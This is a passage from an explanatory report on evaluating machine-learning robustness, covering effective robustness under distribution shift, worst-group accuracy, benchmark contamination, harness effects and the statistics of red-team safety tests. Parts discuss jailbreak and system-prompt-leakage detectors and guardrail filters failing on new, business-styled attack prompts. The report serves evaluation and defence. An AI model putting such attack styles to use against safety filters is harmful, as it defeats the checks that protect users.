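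The last bracket is sampling error, which was only about 1 point with 10,000 images. The first is overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had reused for nearly a decade while tuning their models. If overfitting were the main cause, later models should have gained less and less on the new images, but each extra point on the old ImageNet test brought about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 brought 1.7. This comparison would not detect overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but the most likely cause is the middle bracket, a difference between the populations.

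The team then found a way to change that difference. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how many workers had to agree that a picture showed its class:

| How the team chose the pictures | Average share of workers selecting a picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same agreement as the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement for each picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
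| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them. A description like "new photographs of the same kind" is therefore too vague about the domain of changes to support a claim of robustness.

The ranking of models hardly changed. For ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

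with both in percent. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old test, which gives a prediction of 66.7%. It actually scored 67.0%.

### Three scores for the same shift

The most direct KPI under shift is accuracy on the shifted data, but it doesn't show why a model does well. A model may score high because it is robust to the shift or just because it is more accurate in general.

The drop from clean accuracy hides how accurate a model is on the shifted data, and it tends to favour models with high clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model that started at 98.4% lost 2.9 points and the one that started at 85.6% lost 12.5, though both were close to the same line relating shifted accuracy to clean accuracy. The first model's smaller drop was therefore predictable from its higher clean accuracy.

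*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), introduced a score that allows for this, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on clean data, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted data, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. A model on the line given by β has a ρ of zero.

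In the invented comparison, the developer collects items from a new source and tests A and B on them. Results from other models suggest the simplified baseline β(x) = 1.5x − 59, in percent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 91% |
| Shifted accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| Drop | 12 points | 11 points |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the baseline | 82% | 77.5% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +2.5 points |

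Model A will make fewer mistakes on data from the new source, with 82% accuracy to B's 80%. But only B does better under the shift than its clean accuracy would predict, which is what effective robustness measures. For a customer choosing between them for the new source, shifted accuracy is the better guide. A developer looking for a training method to build on has reason to study B, because whatever protects it from the shift might also help a more accurate model.

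All three scores rank models by acc₂ − m × acc₁, with different values of m. Setting m = 0 gives shifted accuracy, m = 1 gives the drop with its sign reversed, and m = 1.5, the slope of this baseline, gives the same ranking as effective robustness. A's lead over B is 2 − 3m points, so A ranks first if m is below two thirds and B ranks first if it is above. The order depends on the baseline's slope but not its intercept.

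B's effective robustness of +2.5 points is also uncertain. If the shifted test had 1,000 items, B's 80% would have a margin of error of about ±2.5 points. The baseline also multiplies the ±1.8-point margin on B's clean accuracy by 1.5. Combined, these put a margin of about ±3.6 points on B's effective robustness, not counting any error in the baseline itself. The developer would need more test items to show that B's effective robustness is above zero.

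A high ρ can coincide with poor accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models on video, counting a clip as correct only if the model classified every frame in a group of close neighbours correctly. On one of their two video sets, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network with ordinary training. The researchers call this accuracy difference relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model with the protective measure and f is the one without it. They expect a useful protective measure to make both ρ and τ positive.

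### Fitting the baseline

To estimate β, researchers test many ordinary models with a wide range of clean accuracies on both datasets, plot one accuracy against the other and fit a line. They usually transform the axes first. A straight line in percentages eventually predicts impossible values, as the one for A and B does for any model with clean accuracy below 39%, where it gives a negative result. The logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The baseline becomes

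β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where w and b come from the fit and expit turns the result back into an accuracy.

Another common choice is the probit transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the matching point on a normal curve. Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of why it gives straight lines. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), then the classifier's accuracy is

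Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

On the probit scale, accuracy is linear in s for each test set, even when μ and σ differ, so accuracy on one test set is a linear function of accuracy on another.

The same model explains why weaker classifiers lose more accuracy. With σ = 1, raising the average difficulty by 0.5 moves every classifier down by 0.35 on the probit scale. A classifier that scored 90% falls to 82%, while one that scored 70% falls to 57%. Both have zero effective robustness. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

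Taori and colleagues fitted their baselines on 78 ImageNet models with standard training and no added robustness methods. Their full study covered 204 models in 213 test conditions, including the re-collected ImageNet, other sets of unmodified images, and synthetic corruptions. On the re-collected images, the fitted line matched the results almost perfectly, and most methods meant to improve robustness left models on it. People score about the same on the original and re-collected images, so the models' drop in accuracy isn't inevitable.

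Training on much more data sometimes helped. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had a ρ of 2.1 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.2. The largest reduction in the drop was from 8.6 points to 7.5.

Methods for *domain generalisation*, which train on several sources of data to do well on a new one, had a similar setback. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran the same tests on nine algorithms across seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training was as good as any of them. A later review in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent test procedures. It also reports that large gaps remain on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

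A single line isn't always the right baseline. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while among models with higher clean accuracy, each additional percentage point comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's clean accuracy. A single line through all the models would give ordinary models large positive or negative values of ρ.

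### Accuracy on the line, and off it

Miller and colleagues checked how common these lines are, using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. Changing a model's design, settings, training length or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

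| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to its re-collected version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 with added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

The clearest exception was a set of tissue slides in which models have to detect breast cancer. On slides from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Because clean accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital don't follow a line, there is no meaningful β, and the only way to learn how well a model does there is to test it on that hospital's slides.

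The team's theory suggests when models may stray from the line. It represents two classes as clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and the shift as a move of those clouds in a partly random direction. If the training data hold no information about that direction, the move barely affects any particular linear classifier, and all of them end up close to one line. They may not stay close to it if an attacker picks the direction after seeing the model. Extra training data that reveal something about the shift can also move a model off the line, in which case it may land above it.

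Sometimes better clean accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled data and nuisance features, parts of the input with no bearing on the answer, can be enough to cause this. A model can use nuisance features to memorise the wrong labels, which does little harm until a shift changes those features. The researchers proved how these conditions lead to large errors under shift for a linear classifier. Choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy would then be a mistake, and a developer could not detect it without shifted test data.

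Work from 2025 and 2026 shows both patterns. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image models lost less accuracy under shift, but the number of parameters explained nothing further after the researchers controlled for clean accuracy, so those models were on the line. Pathology looks less orderly. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reviews a study in which many pathology models encoded differences between medical centres more strongly than the biology. Such a model could score well at hospitals in its training data and badly elsewhere, much as on the tissue slides. In another study in the same review, a compact model was more robust than larger ones to changes in staining and scanning.

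For tabular data, *Data Curation Matters* (2025) uses R² to judge whether a linear trend exists before relying on it. It also plots macro F1 alongside accuracy. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms in each class and gives every class equal weight. This is useful because shifts often come with a change in how common the classes are, which accuracy alone can fail to show clearly.

Where a line does exist, developers may be able to forecast accuracy on the new source without labelled data from it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, so does agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. Agreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance under shift, found that another agreement-based method's predictions had rank correlations of 0.93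 and 0.98 with actual performance on two shifted datasets. The method performed well even though the models' stated confidence was badly off on both datasets, which violates an assumption in the original argument for the method.

### When the training data already contain the shift

Effective robustness relies on the assumption that the clean test resembles the training data of every model compared. This was reasonable when researchers trained nearly all their models on ImageNet, but it fails for foundation models, which learn from broad collections of web data. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with their captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. On the ImageNet baseline, CLIP models seemed to have far more effective robustness than any earlier models.

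*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the result depends on the choice of clean test. It compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it showed accuracy on a YFCC test. Models look robust when the clean test doesn't match their training data, because they score poorly on it and the baseline therefore predicts low accuracy for them under distribution shift.

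Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two clean tests at once, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are now the two clean accuracies. The team tried this on models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a huge set of web images with captions) and on mixtures of the two. These are the averages over four shifted test sets:

| | ImageNet models | LAION models |
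|---|---|---|
| Average ρ with one clean test | −5.1 points | +6.0 points |
| Average ρ with two clean tests | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The upper row also shows how much ρ depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. Ordinary ImageNet models have a ρ near zero when the baseline is fitted to them alone. Here they fell 5 points below the baseline because the fit included the LAION models, which raised the line.

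Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. Another reading is that the advantage exists but was counted as accuracy on the second clean test. That test set comes from LAION, which contains many drawings as well as photographs, so it probably measures some of the skill that the "shifted" drawings are supposed to test.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much those drawings matter. The team labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of test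 images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but about 11 million renditions remained in their data.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after removing misplaced pictures from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
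| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The percentage drop on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. The researchers expect a similar drop with larger sets, which they could not test.

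A developer who needs a model for sketches can still rely on the 39.6% score, because it doesn't matter to users where the skill came from. The score is much weaker evidence that the model will perform well on another style of picture that was missing from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises the same concern about foundation models in general, and test sets such as *LAION-C* (2025) are designed for models trained on web-scale data.

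Outsiders usually can't run such checks on commercial models, because the method of Shi and colleagues requires full knowledge of each model's training distribution, which companies tend to keep private. For those models, accuracy on shifted data collected after training ended is easier to defend than any value of ρ, though new photographs may still resemble the ones in the training data.

### Worst-group accuracy

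An average over shifted data can hide a group of items on which the model nearly always fails. If testers can divide the items into predefined groups, they can report worst-group accuracy:

WGA(f) = min over groups g of P[ f(x) = y | x belongs to g ]

The groups might be regions, as in the satellite test of Miller and colleagues, where a model's score was its accuracy in its worst region. In research on spurious features, a group is usually a combination of a label and an attribute, as in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025). In an invented test of 1,000 animal photographs, 475 show cows on grass, 475 show camels on sand, 25 show cows on sand and 25 show camels on grass. A model that classifies by background alone would have an overall accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

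If only the proportions of the groups change, a model's overall accuracy can't fall below its worst-group accuracy, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. The background-reading model has a worst-group accuracy of zero, and its overall accuracy would fall to zero in a country where all the cows live on sand and all the camels on grass. The lower bound is no longer guaranteed if the pictures within a group change too.

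Improving accuracy on the worst-performing group can reduce it elsewhere. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples of misleading correlations. As these examples became more varied, the models improved on items with kinds of misleading correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data, but got worse on ordinary items. A comparison that reported only one of these results would hide the trade-off.

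To compute worst-group accuracy, testers need a group label for every test item, and they must define the groups before they see the results. Some training methods also need group labels for the training data, because they lower the model's error on the worst group. Records often include the region or hospital, but rarely the background of a photograph. If nobody recorded the relevant attribute, an analyst first has to find the weak subsets through exploratory analysis.

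The lowest accuracy across groups is unreliable when the groups are small. With 25 items and a true accuracy of 80%, a group's measured accuracy has a margin of error of about ±16 points. If a model is tested on ten such groups and its true accuracy is 80% on each, there is about a two-in-three chance that it scores 68% or lower on at least one. A model tested on more groups, or on smaller ones, will tend to look worse even if it is no less accurate, so both models in a comparison need to be tested on the same groups and items.

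## Cases the model has not seen

Worst-group accuracy covers only groups that testers have defined and collected items for. In use, a model also meets unseen cases, meaning items, categories, combinations or types of attack that were absent from the data used to build it. Each kind needs its own test, because a model can cope with one and fail on another. Take a model that looks for adverts for banned goods on a shopping website:

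| What is new | What testers keep out of the training data | Example of a test item |
|---|---|---|
| An item of a familiar kind | Adverts chosen at random | One more English advert for a knife |
| A category | All adverts for one type of goods | An advert for fireworks |
| A combination | All adverts that pair two particular features | A Spanish advert for a knife, when training included English adverts for knives and Spanish adverts for drugs |
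| A type of attack | All adverts that use one trick to avoid detection | An advert that names the product only inside a picture |

### Splitting the data

A random split tests new items of a familiar kind, so it measures ordinary clean accuracy. The result can be misleading when the data contain near-copies, because one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors, describes an extreme case in a public collection of attacks, where the prompts from one method all shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping all versions of a request, or all scans of one patient, in the same set.

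To test a model on new categories, testers remove one category from the training data, train the model and test it on the removed items. They then put the category back and repeat with the next one. Each round means training another model, which costs too much for the largest ones. The model must also be able to give the correct answer. A classifier whose only answers are "cow", "camel" and "goat" will get every horse wrong, so testers need a broader question, such as whether an advert breaks the rules, or an extra answer that means "none of these".

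In a test of new combinations, every part of each combination must appear in training. Suppose a set of photographs shows three animals on three backgrounds, in all nine pairings. Testers could withhold cows on sand, camels on snow and goats on grass. The model would still train on each animal with two backgrounds and on each background with two animals, so an unfamiliar animal or background couldn't explain its mistakes on the withheld pairs.

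To test a model on new types of attack, testers leave one family of attacks out of its training at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this in four rounds for AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the unseen family, with no false alarms.

An earlier experiment suggests why the figure might be so high. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a classifier was nearly perfect on three unseen jailbreak types when similar types remained in its training data. The more a type's strategy differed from the rest, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. AdvGuard's four families all have the same goal, so they may also be similar to one another. Leaving out the most common jailbreak type also left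 the classifier with the least data to learn from, which could lower its score even if the type were easy to recognise. Removing the same number of random items in a separate run would show how much of the loss comes from having less data.

In the invented comparison, the developer kept the same categories out of both models' training data, then tested the models on 200 items from those categories. A gets 140 right (70%) and B gets 122 right (61%). A's accuracy is 24 points below its clean accuracy and B's is 30 points below, so A does better on both the level and the drop. Even if chance does not explain the gap, the result is better evidence about these particular categories than about new categories in general. If all 200 items came from two categories, for example, the developer would have only two cases from which to generalize to other new categories.

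### Robustness or generalisation?

Researchers have long used "generalisation" to mean success on new items, and some would use it for all unseen cases. Freiesleben and Grote therefore distinguish a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a model generalises if it makes few errors on new items from the same distribution as its training data. They don't count this as robustness, because nothing in the environment has changed.

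In the broad sense, generalisation includes success on data from a different distribution, which is close to their own notion of robustness. They still prefer to speak of robustness, mainly because claims of broad generalisation tend to leave open which distribution the model must cope with, how far performance may fall, and whether the model must first do well on familiar data. They add that generalisation concerns only performance in use, while robustness can also concern single predictions or the explanations that accompany them. Their definition of robustness is also causal, so it can help developers improve a model as well as test it.

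Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish robustness from extrapolation, which means predicting outside the range of the training data. For a model trained on inputs from 1 to 5, a prediction for 3 is interpolation and a prediction for 10 is extrapolation. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, whereas a robustness claim can cover changes in that relation. They conclude that extrapolation is at most one type of robustness.

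The point about open conditions is the most useful one for comparing models, though it supports precise claims more than the choice of a particular word. "Generalises to unseen categories" would be just as clear as "robust" if the claim listed the categories and the permitted drop in accuracy. Accuracy on new items of a familiar kind belongs under clean accuracy. Results for new categories, combinations and attacks can support a claim of robustness if testers state what they left out of the training data and how far accuracy may fall.

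### When test items leak into the training data

Testers can leave a category out of the training data only if they control that data. Companies train language models on huge collections of web pages and code, which may include public test items along with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It raises a model's score without making the model better at new problems.

SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, shows how leaks happen. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the unrepaired code, and has to write a repair that passes tests it can't see. The original repairs are in public code collections that many AI companies use for training.

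OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's solution and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini could do this when given only the task's ID.

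Memorised details help most when the hidden tests are unfair. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the model had no reason to add. One task depended on an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which software version had introduced it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

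About 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, left little room for real improvement. OpenAI did not estimate how many points came from memorization, and its published examples are the most striking ones. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

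OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the lower count of broken tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. Lucky guesses or memory could explain passes on the others.

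Answers can also leak during the test itself, and cleaning the training data does not prevent this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### Private, fresh and rewritten tests

Outsiders can look for contamination by comparing a model's score on public items with its score on items it can't have memorised. Testers can get such items by keeping a test private, by writing new ones after the model's training data were collected, or by changing the names, numbers or wording of public ones until a memorised answer no longer fits. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does not publish its attacks, partly so that developers can't tune models to them. However, outside engineers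 can't search a private test for flaws like those in SWE-bench.

A lower score on new items doesn't prove contamination, since the new items may be harder. For instance, every model did worse on the re-collected ImageNet test, but overfitting to the old test was probably not the main cause. A model that finished training before the public items appeared is a useful control. Suppose it scores 60% on the public items and 58% on the new ones, while a more recent model falls from 85% to 65%. Harder items are then unlikely to explain most of the recent model's 20-point drop.

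Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared public and new prompts for ten safety filters, which are models that check requests before they reach a chatbot. The public set had 1,300 prompts from published collections, and the new set had 145 prompts written for the study. Here are the results for five of the filters:

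| Filter | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy on all harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

The 91.0% and 33.8% are accuracies on mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless and should have been let through, compared with only 10 of the new ones. The paper's totals imply that Qwen3Guard detected about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the difference in mixture doesn't explain its drop in accuracy.

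Contamination might explain why Qwen3Guard scores lower on new prompts than on public ones, but Young accepts that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also use a different type of attack. A typical public prompt asks openly for something harmful, such as a program that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, while many of the new ones sound like ordinary business, such as someone claiming to work for a supplier and asking how to get access to a database. Some labels are debatable too. One example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and a filter that allows this question may not be making a mistake. Testing new prompts in the old, openly harmful style would help separate these explanations. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of them, memory of particular prompts could not be the main reason for its high public score.

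Young suggests that the gap between accuracy on public and new prompts should count for more than overall accuracy when choosing a filter. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is the best filter by that measure, with a drop of 6.5 points, though its accuracy on public prompts is 56.2%. But a filter that blocked everything would beat them all on this measure, because it would score about 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones. Of the five filters shown here, the two with the smallest drops also made the most mistakes on harmless prompts. A fairer comparison would report accuracy on new harmful and new harmless prompts separately, and would need far more than 10 harmless ones.

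### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even on entirely new tasks, a score may depend on more than the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score also reflects how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results, 62.7% and 99.9%, for one model on the same semi-private games. The difference comes largely from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves.

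| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, changing the harness adds about 36 points.

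OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for such features shortly before. On the public games, the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters.

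OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future general AI should be able to win under those conditions. It now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled. The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies. The adapter score is more relevant for predicting how well a product will work, but rival products should then also be tested with their own makers' features.

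Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the same harness, Astra led by about 55 points, which is still a very large improvement. Both of Astra's scores are for new games in a fixed format with predictable rules, and ARC Prize warns that such games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

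### What zero failures prove

Safety tests sometimes end without a single failure. Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test. As with repeated attacks, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the model's true failure rate. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 520 trials, the approximation gives 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. A test with no failures is compatible with any failure rate below that. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

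Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, a higher rate p₁ and a lower rate p₀. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the result under the higher rate by its probability under the lower one. For no failures, it is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower one. Kaur assumes that the lower rate is half the higher one. With 520 trials, the ratios are:

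| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

If someone initially considers failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, a clean result lowers their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%, while one failure raises it to 61%. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence about the rarest failures, though it would be strong evidence if the choice were between 1% and 0.5%.

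Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, but its main calculations are correct. Kaur calculates that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. This comparison is easy to misread because both results favour the safer hypothesis at those rates. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials on average, so even a single failure suggests a lower rate. A clean result outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only if that rate is between roughly 0.13% and 0.27%.

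The evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1%, which is unsafe, or 0.5%, which is safe, and both seem equally likely at the start. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

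These numbers rely on the trials being independent, but prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and, for exact work, recommends a statistical model that accounts for which prompts share a template.

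Zero recorded failures is also weaker evidence of robustness when the judge misses real failures. The upper bound on the failure rate must then be divided by the fraction of failures the judge detects. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one judge found only 10 of the 26 successful attacks on a model. If a judge with that detection rate recorded no failures in 520 trials, the upper bound would be about 1.5%.

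The test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the messages. This is expected, because most users aren't attacking the chatbot. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unclear how closely the test requests resemble them.

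Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, with far fewer trials. If an attack campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list of prompts with break rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that. If the campaign would break the safe model 85% of the time, the ratio is only 0.67. Testers therefore need to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and estimate how often it breaks an acceptable one. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends 100 messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones.

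The same reasoning applies to whole families of attacks. A model may withstand thousands of prompts from ten families, but these count as only ten trials for predicting whether it will withstand a new one. Even if the ten were a random sample of all families, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that would break the model is 26%. With four families, as in the test of AdvGuard, it is 53%. The risk from real attackers is higher, because they look for methods that the model's developers haven't tried.

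## Whether the notions rank models the same way

The invented models A and B each come out ahead on some tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 91% | A |
| Robust accuracy at one ε | 42% | 56% | B |
| Mean accuracy over rewordings | 90% | 89% | A, narrowly |
| Items right on all 20 rewordings | 68% | 80% | B |
| Accuracy on data from a new source | 82% | 80% | A |
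| Accuracy on unseen categories | 70% | 61% | A |

If scores on one test reliably predicted scores on another, a developer could skip some of the tests. Two models are too few to show whether they do, so researchers have tested dozens or even thousands of models and calculated how scores on different tests correlate. The main studies date from 2019 to 2023 and cover image classifiers.

### Controlling for clean accuracy

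Better models tend to score higher on everything, so two robustness scores can be correlated even if they have nothing else in common. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy will probably beat one with 50% both on blurred photographs and on photographs from another country, because it is better at recognising objects. A developer choosing between models of similar accuracy needs to know whether a model that does better on blurred photographs than its clean accuracy predicts will also do better than predicted on those from another country.

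A partial correlation addresses this. For two robustness scores u and v and clean accuracy c, it is

r(u, v | c) = [r(u, v) − r(u, c) · r(v, c)] / √[(1 − r(u, c)²)(1 − r(v, c)²)].

Suppose u and v each have a correlation of 0.9 with clean accuracy and 0.81 with each other. The numerator of their partial correlation is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so clean accuracy accounts for the whole correlation between u and v. If the correlation between u and v were 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.47.

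*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 image classifiers from 12 groups on 23 robustness metrics. The tests included ImageNet-C, the re-collected ImageNet, video frames and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and cluttered rooms. Accuracies on the eight robustness datasets were all highly correlated.

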